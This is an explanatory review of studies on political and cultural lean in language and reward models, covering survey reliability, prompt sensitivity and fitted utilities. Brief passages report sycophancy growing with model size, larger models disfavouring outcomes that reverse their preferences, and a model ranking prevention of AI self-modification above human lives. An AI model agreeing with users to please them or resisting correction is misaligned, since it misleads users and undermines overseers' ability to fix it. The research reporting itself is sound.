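TwinViews, a collection of 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, was used to measure the political lean of reward models. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in length and style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide. A reward model leans left if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Three existing reward models trained on people's preferences between answers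 all leaned left.

Human preferences might have a political leaning, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements, such as that the ozone layer protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation, to false ones. They used four datasets: school science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions, and everyday facts and falsehoods written by other models. They removed the little political content they could find, about 2% of the misconceptions data and less than 1% of each of the others. They then trained base models of three sizes on each dataset, for 12 combinations, and used the resulting models to score the TwinViews pairs.

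In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model preferred the left-leaning statements. The lean usually grew with model size. The table shows the lean on each topic, calculated by adding the topic's effect to the general lean in the paper's regression. Negative numbers indicate a left lean.

| Topic | Models trained on human preferences | Models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
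| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order within each column can be compared. The preference figures are also imprecise, and the one for taxation could easily be zero.

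The order in the right-hand column weakens the reply that the lean reflects facts. If learning the truth pulled models left because the facts favor the left, climate change should show the strongest lean, but it shows one of the smaller leans among these topics, and labor unions show the largest. Whether unions deserve more power depends partly on evidence about wages and jobs, but also on how much weight to give workers, owners and customers, which true statements about topics like the ozone layer can't settle. On the death penalty, models trained on truth preferred the right-leaning statements.

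The experiment shows that a political lean can appear in a model whose training data contained almost no politics. Fulay and colleagues did not find out why. They checked whether simple differences in wording between the true and false statements also separated left-leaning statements from right-leaning ones, but a crude word-counting model could explain the lean only for the data that other models had written. They also suggest, for individual topics, that the base models may have already picked up political associations in pretraining. Accurate statements of scientific fact may appear near arguments for left-wing positions in the pretraining data, so a reward model that learned to favour accurate statements could come to favour those positions too, whether or not they are right.

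The experiment has two limitations. GPT-3.5 wrote both statements in every pair, and it may have written one side more persuasively. When another model judged the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 65% of being conservative. The experiment also covered only reward models, and Fulay and colleagues did not test whether an assistant trained with them would lean the same way.

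Researchers can partly separate a model's lean on facts from its lean on values. They can check its answer about what caused recent warming against the evidence, regardless of what either party's supporters believe. Evidence alone cannot settle whether people who refuse work deserve support, so a survey can only be used to compare the model's answer with those of a population. Most political statements mix facts and values. "Government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayer money" is a right-leaning TwinViews statement that combines a claim about prices with a judgment about waste. To isolate the values, a researcher could state in the question how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and how many families it would lift out of poverty, then ask only whether to adopt it.

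The evidence so far suggests that values account for much of the lean. The 30 topics in the user-ratings study mostly concerned trade-offs that facts cannot resolve, and people still saw a slant. The shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found also suggest this. If a model leaned left because of the evidence, its answers should not change when a Republican asks, unless it departs from the evidence to please the user.

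### Where the centre is

Calling a model left-leaning means comparing it with a centre, and each method defines that centre differently. Faulborn and colleagues define it as equal support for left-wing and right-wing statements, as classified by two of the researchers. Törnberg and Schimmel use the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans. The Political Compass Test uses the point (0, 0), but Debevc and colleagues note that nothing ties that point to the average opinion of any public. In their design, a model that picks answers at random also ends up there, so a score near the centre can mean either moderation or no consistent view.

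Asking a model to identify the political centre does not help much. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) had models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT's answers to different users, found that its answers to users who gave no political information were most like its answers to left-leaning users. The answers also assumed American politics even when the user had not named a country.

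The lean also appears in comparisons outside the United States. Gurgurov and colleagues recount that Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT on questions from European voting-advice websites and found an overlap of more than 72% with the Green parties of Germany and the Netherlands, which are also on the left in their own countries. But a left-right scale can miss other differences in how models treat parties. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* describes a study in which models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens.

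The US government has called for AI free from ideological bias, but Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes that the government has not yet explained how to define or measure that bias. The midpoint between the two American parties is the position of one population at one time, though an American wanting neutral answers might reasonably ask for it. A model adjusted to match the middle of American opinion would be to the right of Britain's Conservatives on health insurance and still far more accepting of homosexuality than most people in Jordan.

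## Answering a survey and holding a value

The comparisons with countries and parties assume that a model's answers to a questionnaire show its values. This is usually safe to assume about people. Someone who tells an interviewer that abortion is never justifiable will probably give the same answer next month, and her view will probably show in how she votes and what she tells a friend. But if a model's answer depended on how the researcher phrased the prompt, or had no connection with the advice the model gives, the answer would be evidence about the questionnaire and little evidence of the model's values.

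Psychologists require a test to be *reliable*, meaning it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and *valid*, meaning the result reflects what its designers wanted to measure. A model that picked the first option on every question would be perfectly reliable, but its answers would not be evidence of its views on abortion. Here, holding a value means expressing it consistently from one setting to another, and neither requirement concerns a model's inner life.

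### Thirty wordings and ten seeds

Nguyen and Ahmad, whose map placed every model they could locate in the self-expression half, designed their study to check reliability. They asked twelve models the map's ten questions in English, and drew the map from the 88 countries with complete survey data on them. Before each question, they instructed the model to answer as a human being. They kept the questions the same but wrote the instruction in 30 versions, giving each of ten identities, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen", a neutral, friendly and combative version. In a separate test, they kept the first neutral instruction and asked each question ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of a model's word choice.

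They combined the results for each model *m* and question *q* in a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The first is the spread of the model's answers over the ten seeds, and the second is their spread over the 30 wordings. The denominator is the spread of the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, a model's own variation is larger than the typical difference between models, and Nguyen and Ahmad count the pair as a failure.

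On national pride, where 1 means "very proud" and 4 "not at all proud", GPT-4o-mini's answers had a spread of 0.32 across seeds, which is what nine identical answers and one answer a step away would give. Their spread across wordings was 0.51, about what an even split between two neighbouring answers would give. The spread between models was 0.70. The ratio is (0.32 + 0.51) / 0.70, or about 1.2, so the pair fails.

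Of the 117 model–question pairs with a ratio, 49 were above 1 and 14 were above 2. The question about abortion was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38, and the question about which qualities children should learn was the most reliable, with a median of 0. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on one, but its ratios are lower bounds, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, so the seed term was always zero.

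Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. GPT-4o's average distance from all countries on Tao and colleagues' version of the map was also 2.4. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models further towards the self-expression and secular ends, away from the traditional countries they already matched worst.

The most striking result is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on the justifiability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Nguyen and Ahmad describe these as departures from the model's most common response, but their chart compares each answer with the one the model gave to the first wording. That first answer appeared in only five of the 30 wordings, and the answers were too tightly bunched (a spread of 1.23 on a ten-point scale) for every other answer to be as rare, so it cannot have been the most common. A model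 that answered 7 to the first wording and 8 to most of the others would have a similar count. The result shows that one wording is a poor guide to the model's usual answer, but not that the model swings between acceptance and condemnation.

### Refusals as missing data

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and the Arabic-language model AceGPT refused the one on national pride. A refusal has no spread, so a careless calculation would score it as perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these three model-question pairs, which left them with 117 ratios instead of 120 and two of their twelve models without a position on the map.

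Survey researchers worry that people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. The same concern applies to models. Developers train them to be cautious about homosexuality, abortion and nation, and attitudes to these subjects account for much of the separation between countries on the map. A map of models therefore shows only those that will answer such questions, and Nguyen and Ahmad expect refusals to become more common.

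Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the results worse. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the survey's own wording. The reworded question had the highest median ratio of the ten, 1.45. When they went back to asking how important God is in the respondent's life, the median fell to 0.95.

### What the ratio can and cannot test

The denominator of Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio, which they call the "cultural signal", measures how much the models differ from one another and doesn't use any country's answers. The ratio therefore rises when models agree. Suppose the twelve models' average answers on homosexuality all lay between 8.8 and 9.2, with a spread of 0.15, and each model's own variation was 0.3. Every ratio would be 2 and every model would fail, even though a country with an average of 2 would be about seven points away from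 all of them, which is far more than the models' own variation.

The ratio is lower when models disagree. Claude's answers on homosexuality changed a lot, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models' averages were further apart on that question than on any other. A high ratio is therefore a reason to doubt that Claude and Mistral differ. It has little bearing on whether both models are far from Tajik answers, which depends on how each model's variation compares with its distance from those answers.

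The ratio is also strict. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two sources of variation together as a deliberately cautious upper limit, but when sources are independent, statisticians usually take the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o-mini on national pride, that gives 0.60 instead of 0.83 and lowers the ratio to 0.86, which passes. The ratio also describes a single answer, and an average over many wordings is steadier. But averaging does not reduce the variation from tone if the researcher uses only one tone.

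Nguyen and Ahmad replicated the Western clustering. The ten models they could place averaged 2.97 on the self-expression axis and 0.59 on the secular axis, which puts the average 0.39 units from the GPT position they took from Tao and colleagues. They conclude that the clustering is robust under this way of asking, and that it may come as much from the questionnaire as from the models' training data.

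The order of the answers gives a specific reason for that suspicion. Three of the five questions on the self-expression axis list the self-expression answer first, with "very happy", "most people can be trusted" and "have signed a petition". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the option labelled "A" across 43 models. A model with that preference would lean towards self-expression even if it had no consistent view of strangers or petitions, and none of the 30 wordings reversed the order. Answer order can't explain everything, since several models chose "always justifiable", which is at the far end of its scale.

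The instruction to answer as "an average human being" raises a problem of validity. A model has never signed a petition and has no nationality to be proud of, so the literal task is to estimate what most people would answer. An accurate estimate would put the model near the middle of the world's countries. If the model lands close to Finland, it either estimated badly or gave its own default answers, and its position on the map doesn't show which.

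### Changing the form of the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the differences between countries. They took 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with answers from 15 countries, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a standard deviation between countries of 0.114. They then gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing only the format by reversing the order of the options or asking for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114.

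A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale. National averages on many questions are close together, so a shift of that size can easily reorder countries. It matters much less on a question such as homosexuality, where the most and least accepting countries are several points apart on a ten-point scale.

Khan and colleagues also avoided questionnaires. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which applicant they preferred. When the models had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating, the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model that it was a career coach or a job applicant rather than a hiring manager also changed some preferences.

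In another test, they grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions and compared the result with the grouping based on all six. The match was close to chance for both the human survey data and the models' answers, so agreement with a country on a few subjects is weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

Their best-known example concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and reported that it valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and added a "no preference" option, which GPT-4o chose every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

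Khan and colleagues conclude that the preference largely depends on how the question is asked. The forced answers may still matter, because a system that allocates scarce medicine has to choose, and a neutral survey reply does not show what it would choose. But they are not evidence that the model ranks lives by nationality whenever the subject comes up. Khan and colleagues also say their work does not show that cultural evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

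Political quizzes have the same weakness. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the Political Compass Test to ten models without requiring them to choose one of its four answers. Neither version of GPT-4 ever picked an answer, and the most compliant model did so for only three-quarters of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that did not pick an answer, 95% stressed that the model could not have an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. Researchers who want a score therefore pressure models to choose. One prompt in this study warned that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose, but GPT-4 still hardly ever complied.

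Röttger and colleagues then tested two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, with ten phrasings of the request. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each proposition, and −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion. Those two results are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the quiz's own 2020 chart. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one phrasing and disagreed under another. Both models still scored in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten phrasings.

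When the prompts asked for a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear side, the answers changed again. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither switched in the opposite direction on any proposition. On economic subjects, about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes were towards the right, as were a slightly larger share of Mistral's. The likely cause is the models' tendency to agree, which Faulborn and colleagues' scoring cancels out. If so, the multiple-choice quiz made these two models look more left-wing on the economy than their essays did. Both models are now old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Whatever the model, Röttger and colleagues recommend testing it in the setting of interest and limiting claims to that setting.

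### Test scores and behaviour

Even if a model gives the same answer however a question is worded, that answer could be unrelated to its behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether the two were related in 17 models, using standard psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They compared the sexism score with the wording of reference letters for men and women, the racism score with the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white people moving house, and the morality scores with advice on everyday dilemmas.

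Scores on the different tests were correlated, much as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not predict behaviour on the practical tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, and some models with low sexism or racism scores behaved worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote of a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of praise that can count against women in hiring. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt test item about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The study used only one task per test and fewer than twenty models, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

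Part of the trouble is how models answer questionnaires. Good questionnaires include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined this in 56 models. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary, people's scores on ordinary and reversed items correlated negatively, as they should (−0.69 to −0.82), while the models' scores correlated positively (+0.61 to +0.81). The models tended to give the same kind of reply whatever the item meant, which can make a model look very consistent on a questionnaire without reversed items.

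*STONIC* (2026) compared the order in which models prioritized basic values, such as security and benevolence, on a questionnaire and in their free writing. Across 14 models, the typical correlation between the two orders was 0.04, or practically none. Scoring errors may explain some of this, because the study's human annotators agreed only moderately about which values were present.

### Which claims about skew survive

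The evidence does not support the claim that a particular model is closest to a particular country. Changing the tone or the answer order can move a model further than the distance between neighbouring countries, and small changes in method change which countries are nearest. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person" landed among the Catholic European countries, not beside Finland or the Netherlands. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend dropping every question with a ratio above 1 before drawing cultural conclusions. In their data, this removes four of the ten questions for the median model, and under their own rule a model with missing questions cannot be placed on the map.

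Rankings of models may be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and varied the model's role, the topic, the language and the randomness setting. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models largely held. But the study always showed the options in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios the researchers could classify, the choice that counted towards the score came second. If models differed consistently in how often they picked the second option, the ranking would be equally stable. The study also had no human participants, so the scores cannot show which populations the models resemble.

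The broad direction of the skew has better support, because the studies that find it have different weaknesses. Answer order could push models towards self-expression on the map, but it cannot affect the free-text advice that Jeripity Venkata collected, which was also more individualist than local opinion in most countries. His automated judges may be biased themselves, but the survey comparisons did not use them. Atari and colleagues found a skew in the same direction using far more questions than the map's ten. Separate faults are unlikely to all bias the results in the same direction, though most of this work shares the weakness of relying on fixed answer options.

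Similarly, GPT-3.5 and Mistral remained left-libertarian in every phrasing of the political quiz, but how far they were from the centre depended on one verb in the wording.

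## What changes as models get larger

The claim that the skew "grows with scale" can mean four things. Larger models might move closer to one population, such as Swedes or American Democrats. They might become more like one another, whether or not they move closer to any group of people. Each model might give the same answer more reliably. Or larger models might learn more about other cultures, and so predict more accurately what Danes or Brazilians think, without changing their own default answers.

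A small model that picks points on a ten-point scale almost at random will average about 5.5. If a larger model from the same family answers 8 every time it is asked whether abortion is justifiable, its average is closer to those of the Nordic countries. The averages alone don't show whether the larger model has a different view or has just become consistent enough to show one.

### Movement towards a party or a population

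Before a German federal election, the government's civic education agency publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that compares a user's answers to 38 statements with the parties' official positions. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 statements to open models in German and English. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with Mistral and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1.

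A model earned a full point for giving the same answer as a party, half a point if only one of them was neutral, and nothing if they gave opposite answers. Exler and colleagues then divided imaginary seats among the five parties in parliament according to how much a model agreed with each, and averaged the seats' positions on a scale from −1 (Die Linke, on the left) to +1 (AfD, on the far right).

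Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion scored 14%, and larger models scored 22%. These percentages understate the lean, because every model agrees with every party on something. Suppose a model gave exactly the same answers as Die Linke, and so agreed with the SPD on 65% of points, the Greens on 70%, the CDU/CSU on 35% and the AfD on 30%. If seats are assigned in proportion to agreement, that model would score only 28% left.

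A model that answered at random would score close to zero on this scale, as on the Political Compass Test, and so would one that answered "neutral" to everything. Simplescaling S1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English, so the number can vary widely for the same model. If small models answer less consistently, some of the 13-point gap between the smallest and largest models comes from the larger models' firmer answers. The scale also follows the seating order in the chamber, which puts the Greens at the exact centre, so a model that moved from the SPD to the Greens would appear more moderate.

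In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports, in six languages. They had seven models judge whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named, rather than asking the models opinion questions. A sentence saying that someone "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should get the same judgment whoever is named, but the name affected the judgments of every model in every language.

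The models generally judged the same sentence more favourably when it named a politician of the left or centre than when it named one of the right or far right. This pattern was stronger in Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B than in the smaller Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B. The larger models also judged the centre-right more favourably than the smaller models did, so the shift with size was not simply leftward.

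Part of this growth may come from greater knowledge. A model can treat a little-known member of a foreign parliament as far right only if it has learned who she is, and larger models retain more such details. In line with this, replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency. The larger models also gave more similar judgments across languages. For example, Llama 3-8B showed no significant lean against the far right in Arabic, but Llama 3-70B did.

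Exler and colleagues also placed the parliament that Germans elected on the same scale. It was right of centre, so the larger models were further from it than the smaller ones. This comparison is rough, because a voter chooses one party, while the researchers divided a model's seats according to its agreement with all five. Elbouanani and colleagues did not compare their models with voters. Both studies support the claim that larger models lean further towards one side of party politics, but neither shows that their views move closer to those of any country's population.

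Nguyen and Ahmad placed three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the cultural map. The table gives each model's position and its distance from the average GPT position that Tao and colleagues reported.

| Model | Self-expression axis | Secular-rational axis | Distance from the GPT position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 1.1 |

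The scores don't change steadily with size. Self-expression falls and then rises, while the secular score barely changes and then drops by more than four units. The jump between the 3B and 7B models is about twice the largest shift that changing the prompt's tone caused in any model, so prompt wording is unlikely to explain it. The 7B model is much closer to the GPT models, but the 3B model is farther from them than the smallest model is. All three models are small, and the two smallest score beyond any country on the secular axis, which may mean they handle the questionnaire badly.

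### Firmer answers

The best evidence that answers become firmer comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two events at a time, asked which state of the world it preferred, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because models without a clear preference often pick the same letter every time. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split.

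From these choices they estimated a *utility* for each event, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In the statistical model they used, which goes back to the psychologist Thurstone, an event's utility varies from one choice to the next around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². To predict a choice between *x* and *y*, the researchers divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

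$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model picks *x* is then Φ(*z*), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.0 and the kayak 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference in utility is 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6, so *z* is 1, and the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time. A fitting program looks for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the choices. If the model's choices contradict one another, no set of numbers fits them well.

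Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and compared the results with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More capable models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

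Newer models reach high consistency even when they are small. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven more recent models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5 9B, close to the 95.6% for the commercial Qwen3.6 Plus. However, three of the four sets of outcomes were numbers of lives saved, and a model that always preferred the larger number would be fairly easy to predict.

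A model with firm preferences on bare A-or-B questions may not keep them in other settings. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same kind of choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or on no particular task. In one test, the models chose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For each trait, the researchers compared the choices across every pair of settings. The choices differed significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons for Llama-8B, 22 for Llama-70B and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

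More capable models may therefore answer more consistently when a question is reworded but vary more when the task changes. Five models are too few to establish this, and noise could also explain the pattern, because a real effect of the task is harder to detect if a small model's choices are erratic. Whatever the trend, the result is a reason not to treat the bare question as neutral. All five models favoured countries of the Global North more under the bare question than on average across the tasks, and moved towards the Global South when writing a vlog.

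An older result suggests another limit on how firmly models hold their views. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) measured how often Google's PaLM models repeated a user's stated view, using question sets on politics, philosophy and language research that Perez and colleagues had created in 2022. The rate rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. A model with this tendency agrees more with both conservative and progressive users as it grows, so a test in which the user reveals an opinion could show a growing lean toward that opinion.

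### Models becoming more alike

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more similar as their MMLU scores rose, across models from different companies. They call this utility convergence. They measured it by the cosine similarity between each pair of models' lists of utilities, which is 1 if the lists follow the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. They suggest that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data.

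Two models can also appear to converge just because each becomes more consistent. Statisticians have a formula for how noise weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

*R* is a model's reliability, the correlation between its results on two runs. If the underlying preferences of two models correlate at 0.9, their measured correlation is only 0.36 when both have a reliability of 0.4, but 0.81 when both have a reliability of 0.9. Because the most capable models in this study also made the most consistent choices, some of the measured convergence probably comes from their higher reliability.

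Many of the 500 events are not controversial. Any model that understands the question will prefer $500,000 to $10, and less global poverty to an asteroid impact. Models should agree more on such pairs as they get better at reading, and people in Sweden and Jordan should agree on them too. The convergence is therefore weak evidence that models are converging on abortion or the authority of parents. *The Economist*'s cultural map of 25 frontier models, which Tunguz reproduced, still placed them far apart.

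The clearest evidence on contested subjects comes from a separate set of 150 US policy proposals, including the abolition of the federal death penalty. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the models' choices between proposals, and did the same for more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then plotted them together using principal component analysis, the method behind the cultural map. The axis that accounted for most of the variation separated left from right, and most of the models clustered tightly on the left. The researchers then reduced this lean in one model by training it on a simulated citizens' assembly.

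The politicians were simulated too. Llama 3.3 70B made their choices after a prompt such as "You are Joe Biden", so the chart compares models with one model's simulation of American politicians. The simulation does at least place similar politicians close together, with a correlation of 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. But a language model may exaggerate how consistently politicians follow their party, which would make the gap between the models and the right look wider. The chart shows how the models cluster but doesn't compare them by size.

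Some trends with capability have no obvious connection to Western opinion. Larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, which most people would call an improvement. They also gave lower utilities to outcomes that reversed their strongest preferences, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to correct a model's mistakes.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

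The most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value that GPT-4o appears to place on lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues had the model choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from each country. For each country *X*, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving *N* people:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

An *exchange rate* is the number of people from one country whose utility equals that of one person from another. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, because ln 1 is 0. About ten American lives (*e* to the power 2.3) have the same utility. The paper reports this rate for GPT-4o.

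People in Western countries generally say that lives count equally, and those who do make distinctions tend to favour their compatriots. According to the summary in Arctotherium's post *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, GPT-4o instead valued Nigerian lives most, then Pakistani and Indian lives, with German, British and American lives at the bottom. This order, roughly from poorer to richer countries, is the opposite of what a Western skew would produce. The model cannot have copied it from Americans' stated views, but it may have learned a concern for the global poor or overlearned a rule against favouring rich countries.

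If the finding is sound, it counts against the idea that a model's values are simply those of the population it most resembles on surveys. Its soundness depends partly on the slope of the curve, *a*, because the exchange rate is calculated by dividing the gap between two countries by *a* and using the result as an exponent. In the example, halving the slope from 1 to 0.5 raises the exchange rate for one Japanese life from ten American lives to about a hundred, even though the gap in utility between one Japanese and one American life is the same. A model whose utilities change too little with the number of people will therefore produce extreme exchange rates, and some of what looks like prejudice may be insensitivity to the number of lives.

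The question is also ambiguous. The prompt describes the two options as "observations about the state of the world", and the model has to pick the state it would prefer. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the people in the other option die. A model could read this as a choice between two pieces of news, and might reasonably prefer to hear that lives were saved in a country with poor hospitals. That preference wouldn't show whom the model would rescue if it had to choose.

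Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities were robust by translating the questions into other languages, relabelling the options, introducing typing errors and placing the questions after long software-engineering records. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, but the checks did not change the form of the question or remove the forced choice. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it did so every time.

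Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task and fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money and threats to the AI itself. The overall ranking was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes typically varied by a factor of 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, but in none of them when writing a news article.

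These ratios are not the lives-for-lives rates in *Utility Engineering*, so the factor of 2.47 is not an error margin for the ten-to-one figure. Ratios become unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero, which may explain the most extreme shifts. When the task changes, the exact ratios change but the broad order of preferences stays the same.

Reruns have reproduced the general pattern. Arctotherium applied a similar method to a range of models and found only one that was approximately egalitarian across race and sex. But these reruns use the same kind of forced choice, so they are open to the same objections and can confirm only that models answer such questions this way.

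Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences affect anything else a model does. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking half the time and from the bottom third otherwise. A panel of three other models then compared the results without knowing which was which.

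Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done when the model was simply urged to do its best won 76.8%, so the model could improve and the judges could detect the improvement. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% against work done for no stated cause. Consequences can therefore affect a model's work when its training has targeted them, but its fitted preferences had no detectable effect.

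This doesn't contradict everything in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues found that when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Naming a preferred painting is much closer to the original test than writing a better grant abstract. The exchange rates are evidence about how a model answers when asked to compare lives, but they are a poor basis for predicting how it treats Americans and Japanese people in its ordinary work.

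### Knowledge of other cultures

A larger model might also give better answers about the people it serves. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with Google's Gemma models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. They wrote prompts in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese that asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to report what those people said. They never named a country, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions the model should describe.

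For each topic, the researchers calculated the share of imagined respondents in favour and correlated these shares with the real ones from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study. They then used a regression to see whether models that did better on tests in a language also matched its speakers' views more closely.

Better Gemma models matched public opinion more closely in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this relationship was positive and statistically significant only in English. It was close to zero in Danish, and in Dutch the better models matched Dutch opinion less well. Even the best correlations between models and populations were only around 0.4, whereas the populations in the study mostly correlated with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that simply gave American answers to questions in Danish could therefore have matched Danish opinion better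 than any of the models did.

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may follow instructions better and know more about the country up to a threshold, beyond which other factors matter more. They tested only three models in each family, so this is a guess. The most important predictor was how consistently a model answered a repeated question, so some of Gemma's improvement may again come from less noise.

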